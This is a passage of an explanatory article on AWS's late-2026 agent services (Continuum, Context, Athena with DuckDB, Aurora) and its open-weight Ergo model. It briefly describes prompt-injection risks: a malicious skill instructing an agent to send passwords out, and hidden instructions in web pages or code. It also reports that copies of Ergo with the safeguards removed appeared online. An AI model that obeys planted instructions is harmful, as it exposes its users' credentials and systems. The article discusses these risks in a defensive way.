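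Dickson advises companies to run new rules in log-only mode first, to see what they would have blocked, and to make a named person responsible for each rule. When Greenlight reports that something holds under certain assumptions, he recommends that staff check each one. He also recommends keeping a person involved in any irreversible action until companies have some confidence in the rules.

### What Continuum adds

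Greenlight can control only the agents that someone has connected to it, and a large company may have agents that its security team doesn't know about, which security staff call *shadow agents*. For example, an employee might build an agent to summarize meetings, give it a login with broad access because that was quickest, and then change jobs.

Continuum for agents looks for agents on AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud and builds an inventory of them, with the models they use and the permissions they hold, according to *AWS adds three Continuum security tools for AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026). A security team could then notice that the meeting agent can delete a database. If the agent runs on AWS, Continuum can add it to the company's registry, where access policies apply. *AWS Opens a Gated Preview of Continuum for Agents Across Four Regions* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that customers don't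 have to label their agents or change any code. AWS restricts who can join the preview, which covers two regions in the United States and two in Europe.

Continuum began as a narrower service that finds security flaws in code, ranks them, checks that they are real and helps to fix them (Poireault, 2026, *AWS Unveils A New AI‑Powered Vulnerability Management Platform*). In August, AWS built it into Claude Code, Kiro and Codex so that developers could use it while writing code (Haranas, 2026, *AWS’ OpenAI And Anthropic Coding Integrations To Drive AI Wins Via Security*).

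Another of the December additions covers the *software supply chain*, the outside components that go into a program. Most software contains packages written by strangers, and agents add other components, such as "skills" (instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task). A malicious skill could include instructions to copy passwords to an outside server. Continuum aims to block harmful packages, skills and Model Context Protocol servers during development, before anyone installs them. This complements Greenlight, whose proofs depend on the connected tools working as intended.

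Continuum for threats handles attacks in progress. It combines warning signs from across a company's systems, works out which alerts reflect real attacks, and can cut off a server or disable a stolen login. Because it relies on AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, it can make mistakes that Greenlight's solver can't. For example, it could mistake a busy shopping day for an attack and take an online shop offline. Customers therefore choose how much it may do alone, and they can begin with recommendations that a person must approve. The original Continuum also started in a supervised "learn mode", according to GeekWire's *Amazon unveils new AI agents trying to thread the needle*.

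AWS has published one performance figure for Continuum, an 89 percent success rate in October on a security benchmark called CyberGym-E2E. AWS describes this as 23 percent above the previous public record, which would have been about 72 percent if AWS meant percent, or 66 percent if it meant percentage points. The score is for the older function that deals with flaws in code. AWS also says that thousands of customers have used Continuum since its launch, but the new functions have only just entered preview, so that number is weak evidence about them.

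AWS appears to have given no false-alarm rate for the threat service, and the three additions seem to have had no outside test. The inventory figure a company would most want is the share of its agents that Continuum misses, because Greenlight can't check the calls of an agent that nobody knows about.

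## What data and context services did AWS add for agents?

An agent can follow every rule in Greenlight and still give a wrong answer because it queried the wrong table. Suppose a manager at a phone company asks an agent, "Which customers in Spain are likely to leave?" A good model can write the database query in seconds. But the company may have three tables with names like "customers", one of which nobody has updated since 2023, and the query will run without an error on any of them.

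AWS spent much of its December 2 keynote presenting services to address this problem and the load that agents put on databases. Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice president of agentic AI, called data infrastructure the "unsung hero" of AI, as Albertson (2026) reported in *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic*.

### Why a capable model isn't enough

Large companies rarely keep their data in one place. The phone company might have payments in one database, contracts in another and complaints in a folder of emails. A column called "country" could mean where the customer lives or where the phone is in use, and a "status" of 4 is meaningless without the list of codes. The manager may have permission to see Spanish contracts but not the complaints.

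The agent can't solve this by giving the model all the data. A model's *context* is all the text it receives in one call, including its instructions, the question and any documents, and every model has a maximum context size. A table of 10 million customers at 50 tokens each would be 500 million tokens. It makes more sense for a database to do the counting and for the model to receive only the result.

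*Business context is a “fundamental” requirement for effective AI agents* (Kelly, 2026) defines the narrower term *business context* as the rules, definitions and operational knowledge that agents rely on. One example is the phone company's rule that a customer has "left" after 90 days without a payment.

*Retrieval* means finding the relevant pieces of information and adding them to the model's context. A keyword search is the simplest way, but it misses a document about "cancellations" if the agent searches for "leave". *Vector search* gets around this by turning each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search then ranks texts by a measure such as cosine similarity:

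similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If "customer wants to leave" is (0.8, 0.2) and "cancel my contract" is (0.9, 0.1), their similarity is 0.99. A text about printer paper at (0.1, 0.9) has a similarity of only 0.35 to "customer wants to leave".

Vector search finds texts that sound relevant but may not be correct. The abandoned customer table would score about as high as the current one. A *metadata catalog* helps because it lists a company's tables with their columns, locations and owners, but not the data itself. *Agent memory* is the stored notes an agent relies on between steps or sessions, such as a note that this manager always wants business accounts left out.

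### What customers can use now

Many of the new services are unfinished. Hinchcliffe warned that the parts of AWS's agent platform differ in maturity, and this is true of the data services. The stages below for Context are from Lagonsin (2026), *AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data*; those for Aurora are from Gillin (2026), *AWS adapts its Aurora database to the demands of AI agents*; and those for Athena and DuckDB Scales are from DuckDB (2026), the open-source project's blog.

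| Service or feature | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Context | Maps a company's data and business terms for agents | Generally available |
| Ontologies in Context | Lets a company bring its own agreed definitions | Preview |
| Snowflake and Databricks catalogs in Context | Adds metadata from two rival data platforms | Preview |
| Wider discovery in Glue Data Catalog | Finds more kinds of data and traces where they came from | Preview |
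| Context for code | Helps coding agents understand how applications work | Due early 2027 |
| Amazon Athena powered by DuckDB | Runs queries on stored files with a new engine | Preview; general availability planned for 2027 |
| DuckDB Scales | Spreads one DuckDB query over many machines | In the Athena preview; open-source release planned for the first half of 2027 |
| Aurora database branching | Makes quick, writable copies of a database for testing | Preview |
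| Aurora data groups | Packs many small databases into one cluster | Preview |
| Aurora database cluster groups | Manages hundreds of clusters together | Preview, for Aurora MySQL first |
| Aurora replication to Iceberg tables | Keeps a copy of live data ready for analysis | Preview |
| Adaptive Volumes | Storage feature | Unconfirmed |

According to LeMagIT's *AWS dope ses services à DuckDB pour accélérer les requêtes IA* (2026), DuckDB should reach all of AWS's data services during 2027, which would include Redshift, the data warehouse, and EMR, the service for large data-processing jobs.

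AWS mentioned Adaptive Volumes in its infrastructure keynote, according to クラウド Watch's *顧客の「野心」を支えるインフラとサステナビリティをAWSが解説* (2026). A volume is a virtual disk that AWS attaches to a rented server, and customers normally choose its size and speed. An adaptive volume may adjust one or both automatically, which would suit agents whose storage needs are hard to predict. This is a guess based on the name, and not enough for a customer to plan around.

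### AWS Context

Customers connect Context to their databases and documents, which stay where they are. Context then builds a *knowledge graph*, a network of linked items, such as tables, dashboards and business terms, that shows how they relate. According to Digital Today, Context automatically works out which tables are related, what their columns mean and how reliable each source is. For example, it might find that "cust_id" in the contracts table and "customer_no" in the payments table are the same number. It also learns from how agents use the data.

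An agent that queries the graph gets the relevant sources with the definitions and rules that apply to them. Each result can be traced to its origin. AWS's example is an insurance agent that assesses a water damage claim and cites the exact policy clause behind its answer.

Before this, employees mostly wrote such knowledge into separate prompts and files for each agent, which went out of date. An expert quoted by TechTarget said each team had been building its own retrieval pipeline, and saw one shared, governed layer as a meaningful change. AWS introduced Context in June 2026 along with two simpler tools. AWS (2026) announced a preview that added glossary terms and search by meaning to Glue Data Catalog, its metadata catalog. AWS's *Context intelligence for your data and AI agents at scale* described S3 annotations, which attach searchable notes to stored files.

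The most detailed result comes from the Spanish bank BBVA, which tested Context on loan processing. Its agents answered 54 percent of questions correctly with raw data alone and 89 percent with Context, which rose to as much as 97 percent after staff corrected mistakes.

This is a large improvement, but over a weak baseline. A bank that had already written its main definitions into its agents' prompts would probably have started above 54 percent and gained less. The 97 percent would also be less impressive if it included questions that staff had already corrected, since a system that saves corrections should get those right the second time.

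The other figures are less informative because they give relative gains without starting points. 3M reported that accuracy on its top questions doubled during the preview, so it was at most 50 percent before. Amazon has used an internal version with more than 9 million nodes for over a year, and AWS said agents found the right dashboard 40 percent more often in one test. That could mean a rise from 50 to 70 percent or from 10 to 14 percent.

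### DuckDB in Athena

Once an agent has found the tables it needs, it has to query them. Amazon Athena runs queries in SQL, the standard database language, on files a company keeps in S3 and returns a table of results. The company doesn't have to set up a database server.

Athena's previous engine was based on Trino, open-source software that splits each query among many machines. That works well for huge amounts of data but wastes time on small jobs, because the machines have to coordinate before they can start. DuckDB, by contrast, was originally built to run on one machine. AWS bought DuckLabs, the company behind DuckDB, in August (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS buys DuckLabs to bring DuckDB's embeddable analytics to more enterprises*).

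In the new Athena, a query starts immediately on a single machine. If it is still running a few seconds later, Athena also starts it on a cluster (GeekRadar, *DuckDB comes to Amazon Athena. A single machine gets a head start*, 2026). Athena returns whichever result is ready first and cancels the other run (Mullins, *DuckDB Scales. Who Should Be Worried?*, 2026). Short queries therefore avoid the wait for a cluster, and long ones lose only a few seconds.

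The design is worthwhile if most queries are small. In an interview described in *DuckDB and AWS make the case for single-node analytics* (Faye, 2026), Andy Warfield of AWS and Hannes Mühleisen, one of DuckDB's creators, argue that many analytics jobs fit on one machine. Mullins, whose company sells data software, broadly agrees, but has customers with petabytes of data (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). He thinks these customers may be only the top 1 percent by volume, though they spend a lot.

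AWS's *亚马逊云科技全面选择DuckDB，赋能Agentic时代的数据分析* reports that the new engine is up to twice as fast as Athena engine version 3, and that it cuts costs by up to 50 percent for queries on 100 gigabytes or more. An agent that makes hundreds of small lookups would therefore benefit mainly from the speed.

One outside test supports the speed claim. *DuckDB 2.0 vs ClickHouse, AWS Athena & Postgres Benchmark* (Aleinikov, 2026) found that Athena's DuckDB engine was up to 2.35 times as fast as Trino on 20 million rows. The dataset is fairly small, which favors an engine that starts on one machine.

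GeekRadar reports DuckLabs' own timings for one query on a 100-terabyte test set. The query took 37.5 seconds with 64 workers, 21.1 seconds with 128 and 11.1 seconds with 256. Four times as many workers made it about 3.4 times as fast, which is good scaling, but total machine time rose 18 percent, from 2,400 to about 2,840 worker-seconds.

### What changed in Aurora

Athena is for analysis, while Aurora is AWS's database for daily operations, such as recording an order or a payment. A mistake in Aurora can affect customers immediately, so a coding agent shouldn't test a change to the phone company's billing software on the live database.

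*Database branching* gives the agent a copy to work on. The agent names the database, and about a minute later gets the address of a separate version that it can change freely. Aurora reads unchanged data from the original and stores only what the agent changes, a technique called copy-on-write. If ten agents each change 2 gigabytes of a 1,000-gigabyte database, they need about 20 gigabytes of extra storage, instead of 10,000 for full copies.

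Each branch has its own computing power, which drops to zero when the branch is idle, and Aurora deletes the branch when it expires. Customers pay for the computing they use and for storing changed data. The default limit is 50 branches per cluster. Gillin points out that other PostgreSQL providers already offer branching, and Aurora has had copy-on-write clones for years. AWS's main additions are the automatic cleanup and the tools that let agents manage branches themselves.

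*Data groups* are for the many small applications that companies are likely to build now that agents make software cheaper to write. One Aurora PostgreSQL cluster can hold more than 1,000 databases with separate encryption keys, and a company can restore each group independently. If an experiment becomes popular, the company can move it to a separate cluster in seconds. *Cluster groups* let a company with hundreds of clusters back them up and upgrade them together. A routing layer sends each query to the cluster that has the data.

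The replication feature probably matters most for agents that answer business questions. It continuously copies data from Aurora into tables in Apache Iceberg, an open format that many analytics tools can read. Companies have long used scheduled exports for this, but an agent relying on last night's export will miss customers' cancellations from this morning.

The copy is useful because operational databases are slow at large analyses. In Aleinikov's test, DuckDB and another analytics engine, ClickHouse, were up to 38 times as fast as PostgreSQL, taking 93 milliseconds instead of 3.56 seconds. He tested ordinary PostgreSQL, not Aurora, but the gap comes largely from how the two kinds of database store and read data. PostgreSQL stores each customer's details together, which suits looking up one person, while analytics engines read only the columns they need. AWS had already tried to narrow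 the gap in September by building DuckDB into its PostgreSQL database, as Gillin (2026) reported in *AWS embeds DuckDB in its PostgreSQL DBMS to speed queries*.

### One question, from start to finish

With these services, the manager's question about Spain could go as follows:

1. The agent searches Context for "customers", "Spain" and "likely to leave". It learns that the company counts anyone with an active contract as a customer, that "Spain" means a billing country of ES, and which of the three customer tables is current.
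2. No table can simply list who will leave, because that is a prediction. Context may point to a risk score that the company's data team calculates every month, with a rule that anything over 0.7 counts as "likely". If there is no such rule, the agent should ask the manager what she means. BBVA says its agent does ask when a term is undefined.
3. The agent writes a query that selects customers with country = 'ES' and risk > 0.7, and sends it to Athena.
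4. AWS applies the manager's own permissions. She can't open the complaints, so the agent can't use them either.
5. Athena searches 10 million rows and returns perhaps 4,000. The agent checks them against the Iceberg copy of the billing data and removes people who have canceled since the score was calculated.
6. The manager gets the list, along with the definition of "likely", the tables the agent used and the date of the score.

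She might reply that business accounts don't belong on the list. If the company saves her correction as a rule, the next agent that gets the question will leave them out.

A company could do most of this now, since Context is open to all customers and Athena's older engine can run the query. The fresh billing data depends on a feature still in preview. None of these services improves the risk score, so if the data team's forecasts are poor, the manager's list will contain the wrong people even if it is well sourced.

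### What agents do to database load and cost

An agent can turn one question into hundreds of database queries, which fits Garman's phrase "super users". Sivasubramanian told the keynote audience that "your database is the new bottleneck" and that relational databases can't keep up with agents.

A database that copes easily with today's traffic can slow down suddenly when agents arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, with queries arriving at random and one server handling them in turn, the average response time is

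1 / (μ − λ) seconds,

where μ is the number of queries the server can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive. If the server can handle 100, the average is 20 milliseconds at 50 queries per second, 100 milliseconds at 90, and a full second at 99. Real databases handle many queries at once, but they also slow down sharply near their limit, and customers trying to pay their phone bills would wait along with the agents.

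AWS mainly limits the load from agents by keeping them away from the live database. They can analyze the Iceberg copy and test changes on branches, which have their own computing power. Data groups are meant to stop one busy application from slowing the others in its cluster. Context may also reduce the load, because an agent that starts with the right table doesn't have to search the wrong ones.

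DuckDB's own command-line program has had another safeguard since October. When it detects an agent, it shows how much work a long query is expected to take before starting it, so the agent can decide whether to wait. It also stops the agent's runaway queries early, according to DuckDB (2026) in *Agent Mode in the DuckDB CLI*.

A customer's bill can rise even when each query costs less, because agents may send more queries than analysts do, and AWS gains from that extra use. If a query on a large table costs 50 cents and falls to 25 cents in AWS's best case, an agent that sends ten queries where an analyst would have sent one costs $2.50, five times as much as the analyst's query did at the old price.

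### Wrong definitions, leaks and lock-in

If Context links two tables that don't belong together, every agent in the company may repeat the error, because they all use the same source. Definitions can also become wrong over time, for example after a reorganization. AWS addresses these risks with human review. According to DBTA's *AWS Context Streamlines Intelligence for AI Agents*, staff called data stewards check the relationships that Context has inferred before they go into production, and attach business definitions and usage rules.

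That should catch obvious mistakes, but the stewards have to find time for it. Amazon's internal graph has over 9 million nodes, too many for any team to review by hand. A company would do better to have people check the few hundred terms that matter most, such as "revenue" or "active customer", and treat the rest with some suspicion. Source links help with this, since a manager who checks them can see that an answer came from a 2023 table.

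Context could leak data because it connects sources that used to be separate. Agents inherit the permissions of the person they work for, and Digital Today reports that a company can trace every query to an identity. This is the right design, but it works only if the permissions are correct. Many employees have access to files they have never come across, and a good search tool will find them, so a company should probably clean up its access rights before turning Context on. Branches have a similar problem because they contain production data. For them, AWS offers masking, which hides sensitive values from the agent.

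These additions may also make AWS harder to leave. According to AWS's *Amazon Context正式可用，并支持免费创建上下文图谱*, creating and storing a context graph is free for supported AWS data services, which gives companies a reason to keep their data there. It is unclear whether the offer covers the cost of querying the graph. AWS also now owns the company that develops DuckDB.

AWS can reply that much of the system is open. Agents built with other companies' tools can connect through the Model Context Protocol, Iceberg is an open format, and anyone can run DuckDB without AWS. The planned open-source release of DuckDB Scales would extend that to very large queries. But after two years the graph might contain thousands of corrections from a company's own experts, which would be much harder to replace than a query engine. Before its experts do that work, a company should find out whether it can export the graph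 in a form that another provider's agents could use.

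## What is Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model?

The language model behind an agent can be easier to move than a context graph. Amazon published the weights of its new model, Ergo, on December 1, so a company that builds an agent on Ergo can later run the same model on another provider's servers or its own.

Ergo is the first model from Amazon Frontier Model Research, a team Amazon formed 11 months earlier under DeSantis (Faisal's *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (2026)). Amazon's earlier Nova models were closed. DeSantis said that Amazon hadn't released a new model for a while because it was rebuilding its technology and development process, and that more models will follow (金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026)).

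Amazon designed Ergo for programming and other long tasks that an agent does alone. An engineer might give it a design document and get back a working feature, or a legal team might have it check contracts against a company policy. In one of Amazon's demonstrations, Ergo wrote a complete chess game with a computer opponent from a 31-word prompt. Chess programmers test such code by counting the positions it can reach in a given number of moves, and the counts from Ergo's code matched the known ones.

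Ergo can take in a million tokens at a time and write up to 128,000. It handles only text, so an agent that needs to look at a screenshot has to use another model.

### What the license allows, and where Ergo runs

Companies can use Ergo in commercial products, retrain it on their own data and distribute the result without paying Amazon, as long as they follow its acceptable-use policy (Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, calls the license generous but notes that it isn't open source.

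The main commercial restriction applies to firms that sell access to Ergo through an API. Such a firm needs a separate contract with Amazon if its total revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $20 million in twelve months. A large retailer can put Ergo into its own customer service chat without a contract, because it isn't selling access to the model. The license leaves open whether customers may use Ergo's output to train other models.

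On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. It works with Kiro, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. By December 3, the comparison site ModelIndex listed nine providers of the model in *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), and the cheapest charged 10 percent less than Amazon.

Agents often send the same text repeatedly, so the price of cached input matters too. ModelIndex lists it at 3 cents per million tokens on Bedrock. If an agent sends 200,000 tokens of code with each of 50 calls, that input costs $10 at the normal price. It costs about 49 cents if the cache works on every call after the first.

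Running Ergo privately is expensive. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight B200s, according to Cornelißen. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, support it, although at launch vLLM did so only in a pre-release version. European companies that use Bedrock instead can't yet restrict processing of their Ergo requests to the EU, and AWS may send those requests to data centers anywhere in the world.

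### How the mixture of experts works

Ergo passes each token through a stack of 64 layers. The token enters as a list of 8,192 numbers, which every layer adjusts. The first half of a layer, called *attention*, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second half, the *feed-forward network*, works on each token separately and contains most of the parameters.

In a conventional model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. In a *mixture of experts*, the designers divide that network into many smaller ones, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Ergo has 256 of these "routed" experts in every layer except the first, plus one "shared" expert that every token uses. For each token, the layer does the following:

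1. A small network called the router gives each of the 256 experts a score.
2. The router keeps the eight highest scores and rescales them into proportions.
3. Those eight experts process the token, and the layer combines their outputs in the chosen proportions.
4. The layer adds the output of the shared expert.

If the router had to choose two of four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, it would choose the first and third. Dividing each of their scores by the total of 1.5 gives shares of 60 and 40 percent. The word "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns one expert to Python and another to law. The router learns its choices during training, and consecutive tokens can go to different experts.

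*深拆 Amazon Ergo* (郑, 2026) gives the parameter counts needed to check Amazon's figure of 55 billion active parameters. The routed experts have 1,082.5 billion parameters in total, and each token uses 8 of the 256 experts, or about 33.8 billion parameters. Attention adds 9.7 billion and the shared experts add 8.5 billion, for a total of 52 billion. The other 3 billion or so are presumably in the first layer and in the parts that convert tokens into numbers and back. Ergo uses 5 percent of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, so it needs roughly a twentieth of the arithmetic per token that a conventional model of its size would need.

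Ergo still has to keep all of its experts in memory, because the next token may go to any of them. A busy server also uses most of them at once. If it processes 100 tokens together and the routers choose at random, about 96 percent of the experts in each layer will receive at least one token. The full-precision version takes up 2.22 terabytes. Amazon also offers a smaller version that stores the routed experts' weights in a 4-bit format.

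### Why long prompts take less memory

During attention, the model compares the current token's *query*, a list of numbers, with a *key* from each earlier token. The better the match, the more it uses of that earlier token's *value*, another list of numbers. Servers save the keys and values to avoid recalculating them for every new token. This store, the *KV cache*, grows with the length of the prompt and can take up thousands of times as much space as the text.

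Ergo shrinks the cache in two ways. With *grouped-query attention*, each layer's 64 sets of queries share 8 sets of keys and values, with eight sets of queries to each. This cuts the cache to an eighth of what 64 separate sets of keys and values would need. Ergo also uses *sliding-window attention* in three of every four layers, where each token can attend only 512 tokens back. In the remaining "global" layers, each token can attend to all earlier tokens.

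That makes 48 sliding-window layers and 16 global ones. For a prompt of *n* tokens, where *n* is more than 512, the cache as a fraction of what 64 global layers would need is

(16*n* + 48 × 512) / 64*n* = 1/4 + 384/*n*.

With 2,000 tokens, the cache is 44 percent of the size it would be if every layer were global. The figure falls to 29 percent with 10,000 tokens and almost exactly a quarter with a million. 郑 calculates that the cache for a million tokens takes 32 gibibytes in the global layers and 48 mebibytes in the others, compared with 128 gibibytes if every layer were global.

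The drawback is that most layers can't directly attend to a function defined 100,000 tokens earlier. This is probably a good tradeoff for code, where a line depends mainly on nearby lines and occasionally on distant code. But Amazon's benchmark table has no test of how reliably Ergo finds one detail in a very long prompt.

### The squared ReLU

These techniques are fairly common, but Xie and colleagues described two other features of Ergo as unusual. One is the *activation function* inside each expert, a simple operation between two large matrix multiplications. Without it, the two multiplications would be equivalent to a single one, and the network could learn much less.

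Ergo uses the squared ReLU, max(0, *x*)², which turns negative numbers into zero and squares the rest. The inputs −3, −0.5, 0.2 and 2 become 0, 0, 0.04 and 4. Most open models since Meta's LLaMA use SwiGLU instead. SwiGLU needs three matrices, one more than the squared ReLU, because it passes the input through two matrices, uses one result to scale the other, and passes the scaled result through a third to produce the output.

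Each routed expert in Ergo has about 67 million parameters, judging by 郑's totals. A SwiGLU expert of the same width would have about 101 million, so Ergo's design uses a third fewer weights and multiplications. Designers who use SwiGLU usually make the experts narrower to compensate, so the practical choice is between a wider, simpler expert and a narrower SwiGLU one. The zeros are a further advantage because software can skip the weights that would be multiplied by them.

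Squaring also exaggerates differences. In the example above, 2 is ten times as large as 0.2, but 4 is a hundred times as large as 0.04. One expert's output could therefore be large enough to outweigh the others, even if the router had given that expert a share of only 5 percent. Ergo prevents this by scaling every expert's output to a standard size before applying the router's shares.

Because of this extra step, Amazon couldn't reuse the fast software written for SwiGLU models. According to 郑, Amazon worked with the vLLM project on new code for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Xie and colleagues know of no other leading open model that uses the squared ReLU, although Nvidia's Nemotron models helped popularize it.

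### The residual gate

The other unusual feature controls how the model combines each layer's result with those of earlier layers. Most language models add each result to a running total called the *residual stream*. This total tends to grow with every addition, which can make training unstable.

Engineers measure this growth by the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. If the stream *h* and a layer's new output *x* each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, their sum has a variance of 2. Each of Ergo's 64 layers adds to the stream twice, after attention and after the feed-forward network. With plain addition, the variance could reach 129 by the end.

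Ergo uses a weighted sum instead, *ah* + *bx*, with weights that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = 1. It learns separate weights for each of the 8,192 positions in the list. The variance of the sum is

Var(*ah* + *bx*) = *a*² Var(*h*) + *b*² Var(*x*) + 2*ab* Cov(*h*, *x*).

The last term, the covariance, is zero if *h* and *x* are uncorrelated. With *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.6 and variances of 1, the new variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, the same as before. An ordinary average, with both weights at 0.5, would give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the numbers would shrink at every step.

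Xie and colleagues write that *h* and *x* meet the requirements for this, but that can be only approximately true. The layer calculates *x* from *h*, so the two may be correlated. The correlation is positive if the layer mostly strengthens what is already in the stream and negative if it mostly cancels it. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the variance to 1.48, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.52.

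These errors don't build up without limit, however. Each step shrinks the old stream to 0.8 of its size, and Ergo also scales each new output to a standard size before adding it. If the correlation were 0.5 at every step, the variance would level off at about 3.5, far below 129. The gate therefore works reasonably well even when the assumption behind it is wrong. But at a weight of 0.8, only 11 percent of the original signal is left after ten steps. Positions that carry information through many layers need an *a* much closer to 1, which is a good reason to let the model learn the weights.

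### How good is Ergo?

Amazon compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models and five closed ones. The table shows the strongest open rival and two current closed models. Most scores are percentages of tasks solved, and higher is better.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | Amazon |
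| Ultra Long Horizon (private, very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | Amazon |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | Amazon |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | Amazon for the open models shown; public leaderboard for the closed ones |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 58.3 | Amazon, except Opus 5.5 (public leaderboard) |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | Amazon |
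| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | Public leaderboard |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 87.5 | Amazon |

Amazon says, correctly, that Ergo ranks first or second among these open-weight models on all seven of its coding tests. Ergo came first on all three of Amazon's private tests, but on only one of the four public ones, FrontierSWE v2. It led its closest rival there, GLM 5.3, by 1.3 points. Small differences in setup could account for that gap, because Amazon ran Ergo's test itself, while GLM 5.3's score of 30.2 comes from a public leaderboard. On GDPval-AA, Ergo was sixth of the eight open models, though the top six were within three points of each other.

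DeSantis said Ergo is "not quite as good" as the latest closed models "but it's close". Ergo beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA. But on Ultra Long Horizon, it solved less than half as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra and about a third as many as Opus 5.5. Amazon built Ergo for long tasks, so this is one of the more relevant results, and it doesn't support his claim that Ergo is close. DeSantis's claim that Ergo beats the best models of a few months ago is better supported. On AI SWE, the previous generation's GPT-5.5 scored 55.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 40.8.

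Outside rankings are less favorable. Cornelißen reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis gives Ergo 38 points on its overall index, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the index covers science, general knowledge, coding and office work, so it puts a specialized model at a disadvantage. On the Agent Arena Index, which focuses on agents' tasks, Ergo came fourth among open models and 32nd overall (EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026)). It was the best American open model, but it scored only four points out of more than 1,100 above the runner-up, Inkling 2 Small, which is better at general chat.

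Ergo may still be the better buy for some work. On AI SWE, it averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, against 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. Ergo also solved more tasks, so its cost per solved task was about $2.16, compared with $2.70 for Kimi. Amazon measured these results on its own tasks, and they don't quite match DeSantis's statement that Ergo costs "a fraction" of what similar models do.

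### Safety testing and misuse

Amazon's benchmark table has no safety tests, and press coverage of the launch doesn't appear to report any either. A company would want to know how often Ergo helps with a cyberattack when someone asks, and how often it obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page or a code file. Both risks matter more for a model that can work alone for a long time.

The acceptable-use policy forbids fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberately disabling Ergo's safeguards. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, and Amazon can't take back downloaded copies. The day after the launch, Cornelißen found versions on Hugging Face with the safeguards removed. Using one breaks the license, which may deter a bank but probably not a criminal.

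Amazon also says it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. Millward reports that companies that run Ergo themselves are responsible for their own safeguards.

### Is the design too cautious?

Xie and colleagues call Ergo's architecture "very conservative" and see no innovations in it newer than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Researchers have since proposed several new ways to handle attention and the residual stream, but Ergo uses few of them. Xie and colleagues mean this partly as praise, because they think Amazon was right to concentrate on its training data.

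Their description seems fair, since even the squared ReLU is an older idea. Caution also makes sense for a new team's first model, because an experimental design that fails halfway through training can waste months of work and a great deal of computing time.

The performance of a familiar design is also easier to predict. Amazon trained a series of smaller models and used them to forecast the full model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The forecast was 0.1562 for code and 0.4311 for documents, and the actual losses were 0.1559 and 0.4301. 郑 adds that Ergo's base model needed about a twentieth of the training computation that Kimi K2 Base would need to reach the same loss on code, and about a sixth on documents. The two models have broadly similar designs, so much of that gain may come from better data and training methods, as Xie and colleagues suggest. But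 Kimi K2 is much older than K3.1 Pro, and a model trained mainly for programming should do well on code.

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on most of the public tests, but the two models differ in training as well as architecture, so the scores don't show whether Ergo would have done better with a newer architecture.

### Why would Amazon give it away?

Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, told reporters that no American company with Amazon's reputation was offering an open-weight model. The strongest ones, including Kimi, are Chinese, and DeSantis said customers worry about security, regulation and whether the models will remain available. Open models' share of the tokens passing through a gateway run by the data company Databricks rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November, according to Millward. The increase shows there is demand for open models, but not how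 many of those customers want an American one.

Amazon can also earn money from a free model, because customers need somewhere to run it. Few companies own eight B200s, and LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) predicts the model's size will make it hard to run on a company's own premises. Most users will therefore rent computing power, and many already have an AWS account. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) notes that Amazon tuned Ergo for its own chips. More use of Ergo on Bedrock therefore means more use of Trainium.

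According to LeMagIT, another motive is that Amazon wants models good enough for its own needs. With its volume of coding and customer service, Amazon could save a lot by using Ergo for routine work, and it would depend a little less on Anthropic and OpenAI.

The hosting rule fits the explanation that Amazon expects to profit from computing. Small providers can offer Ergo freely and even undercut Bedrock, which helps the model spread. Microsoft and Google, whose clouds compete with AWS, are far above the $20 million limit and would have to negotiate with Amazon before selling access to Ergo.

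## How does Trainium3SR generate text faster?

Amazon says Ergo writes 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 chips alone and peaks at 2,200 in Turbo mode, according to Dotson's *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (2026). Turbo mode runs on Trainium3SR, which combines the existing Trainium3 accelerator with separate chips that hold a lot of SRAM, a very fast kind of memory, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026). Despite its name, Trainium3SR is not a new version of the Trainium3 chip.

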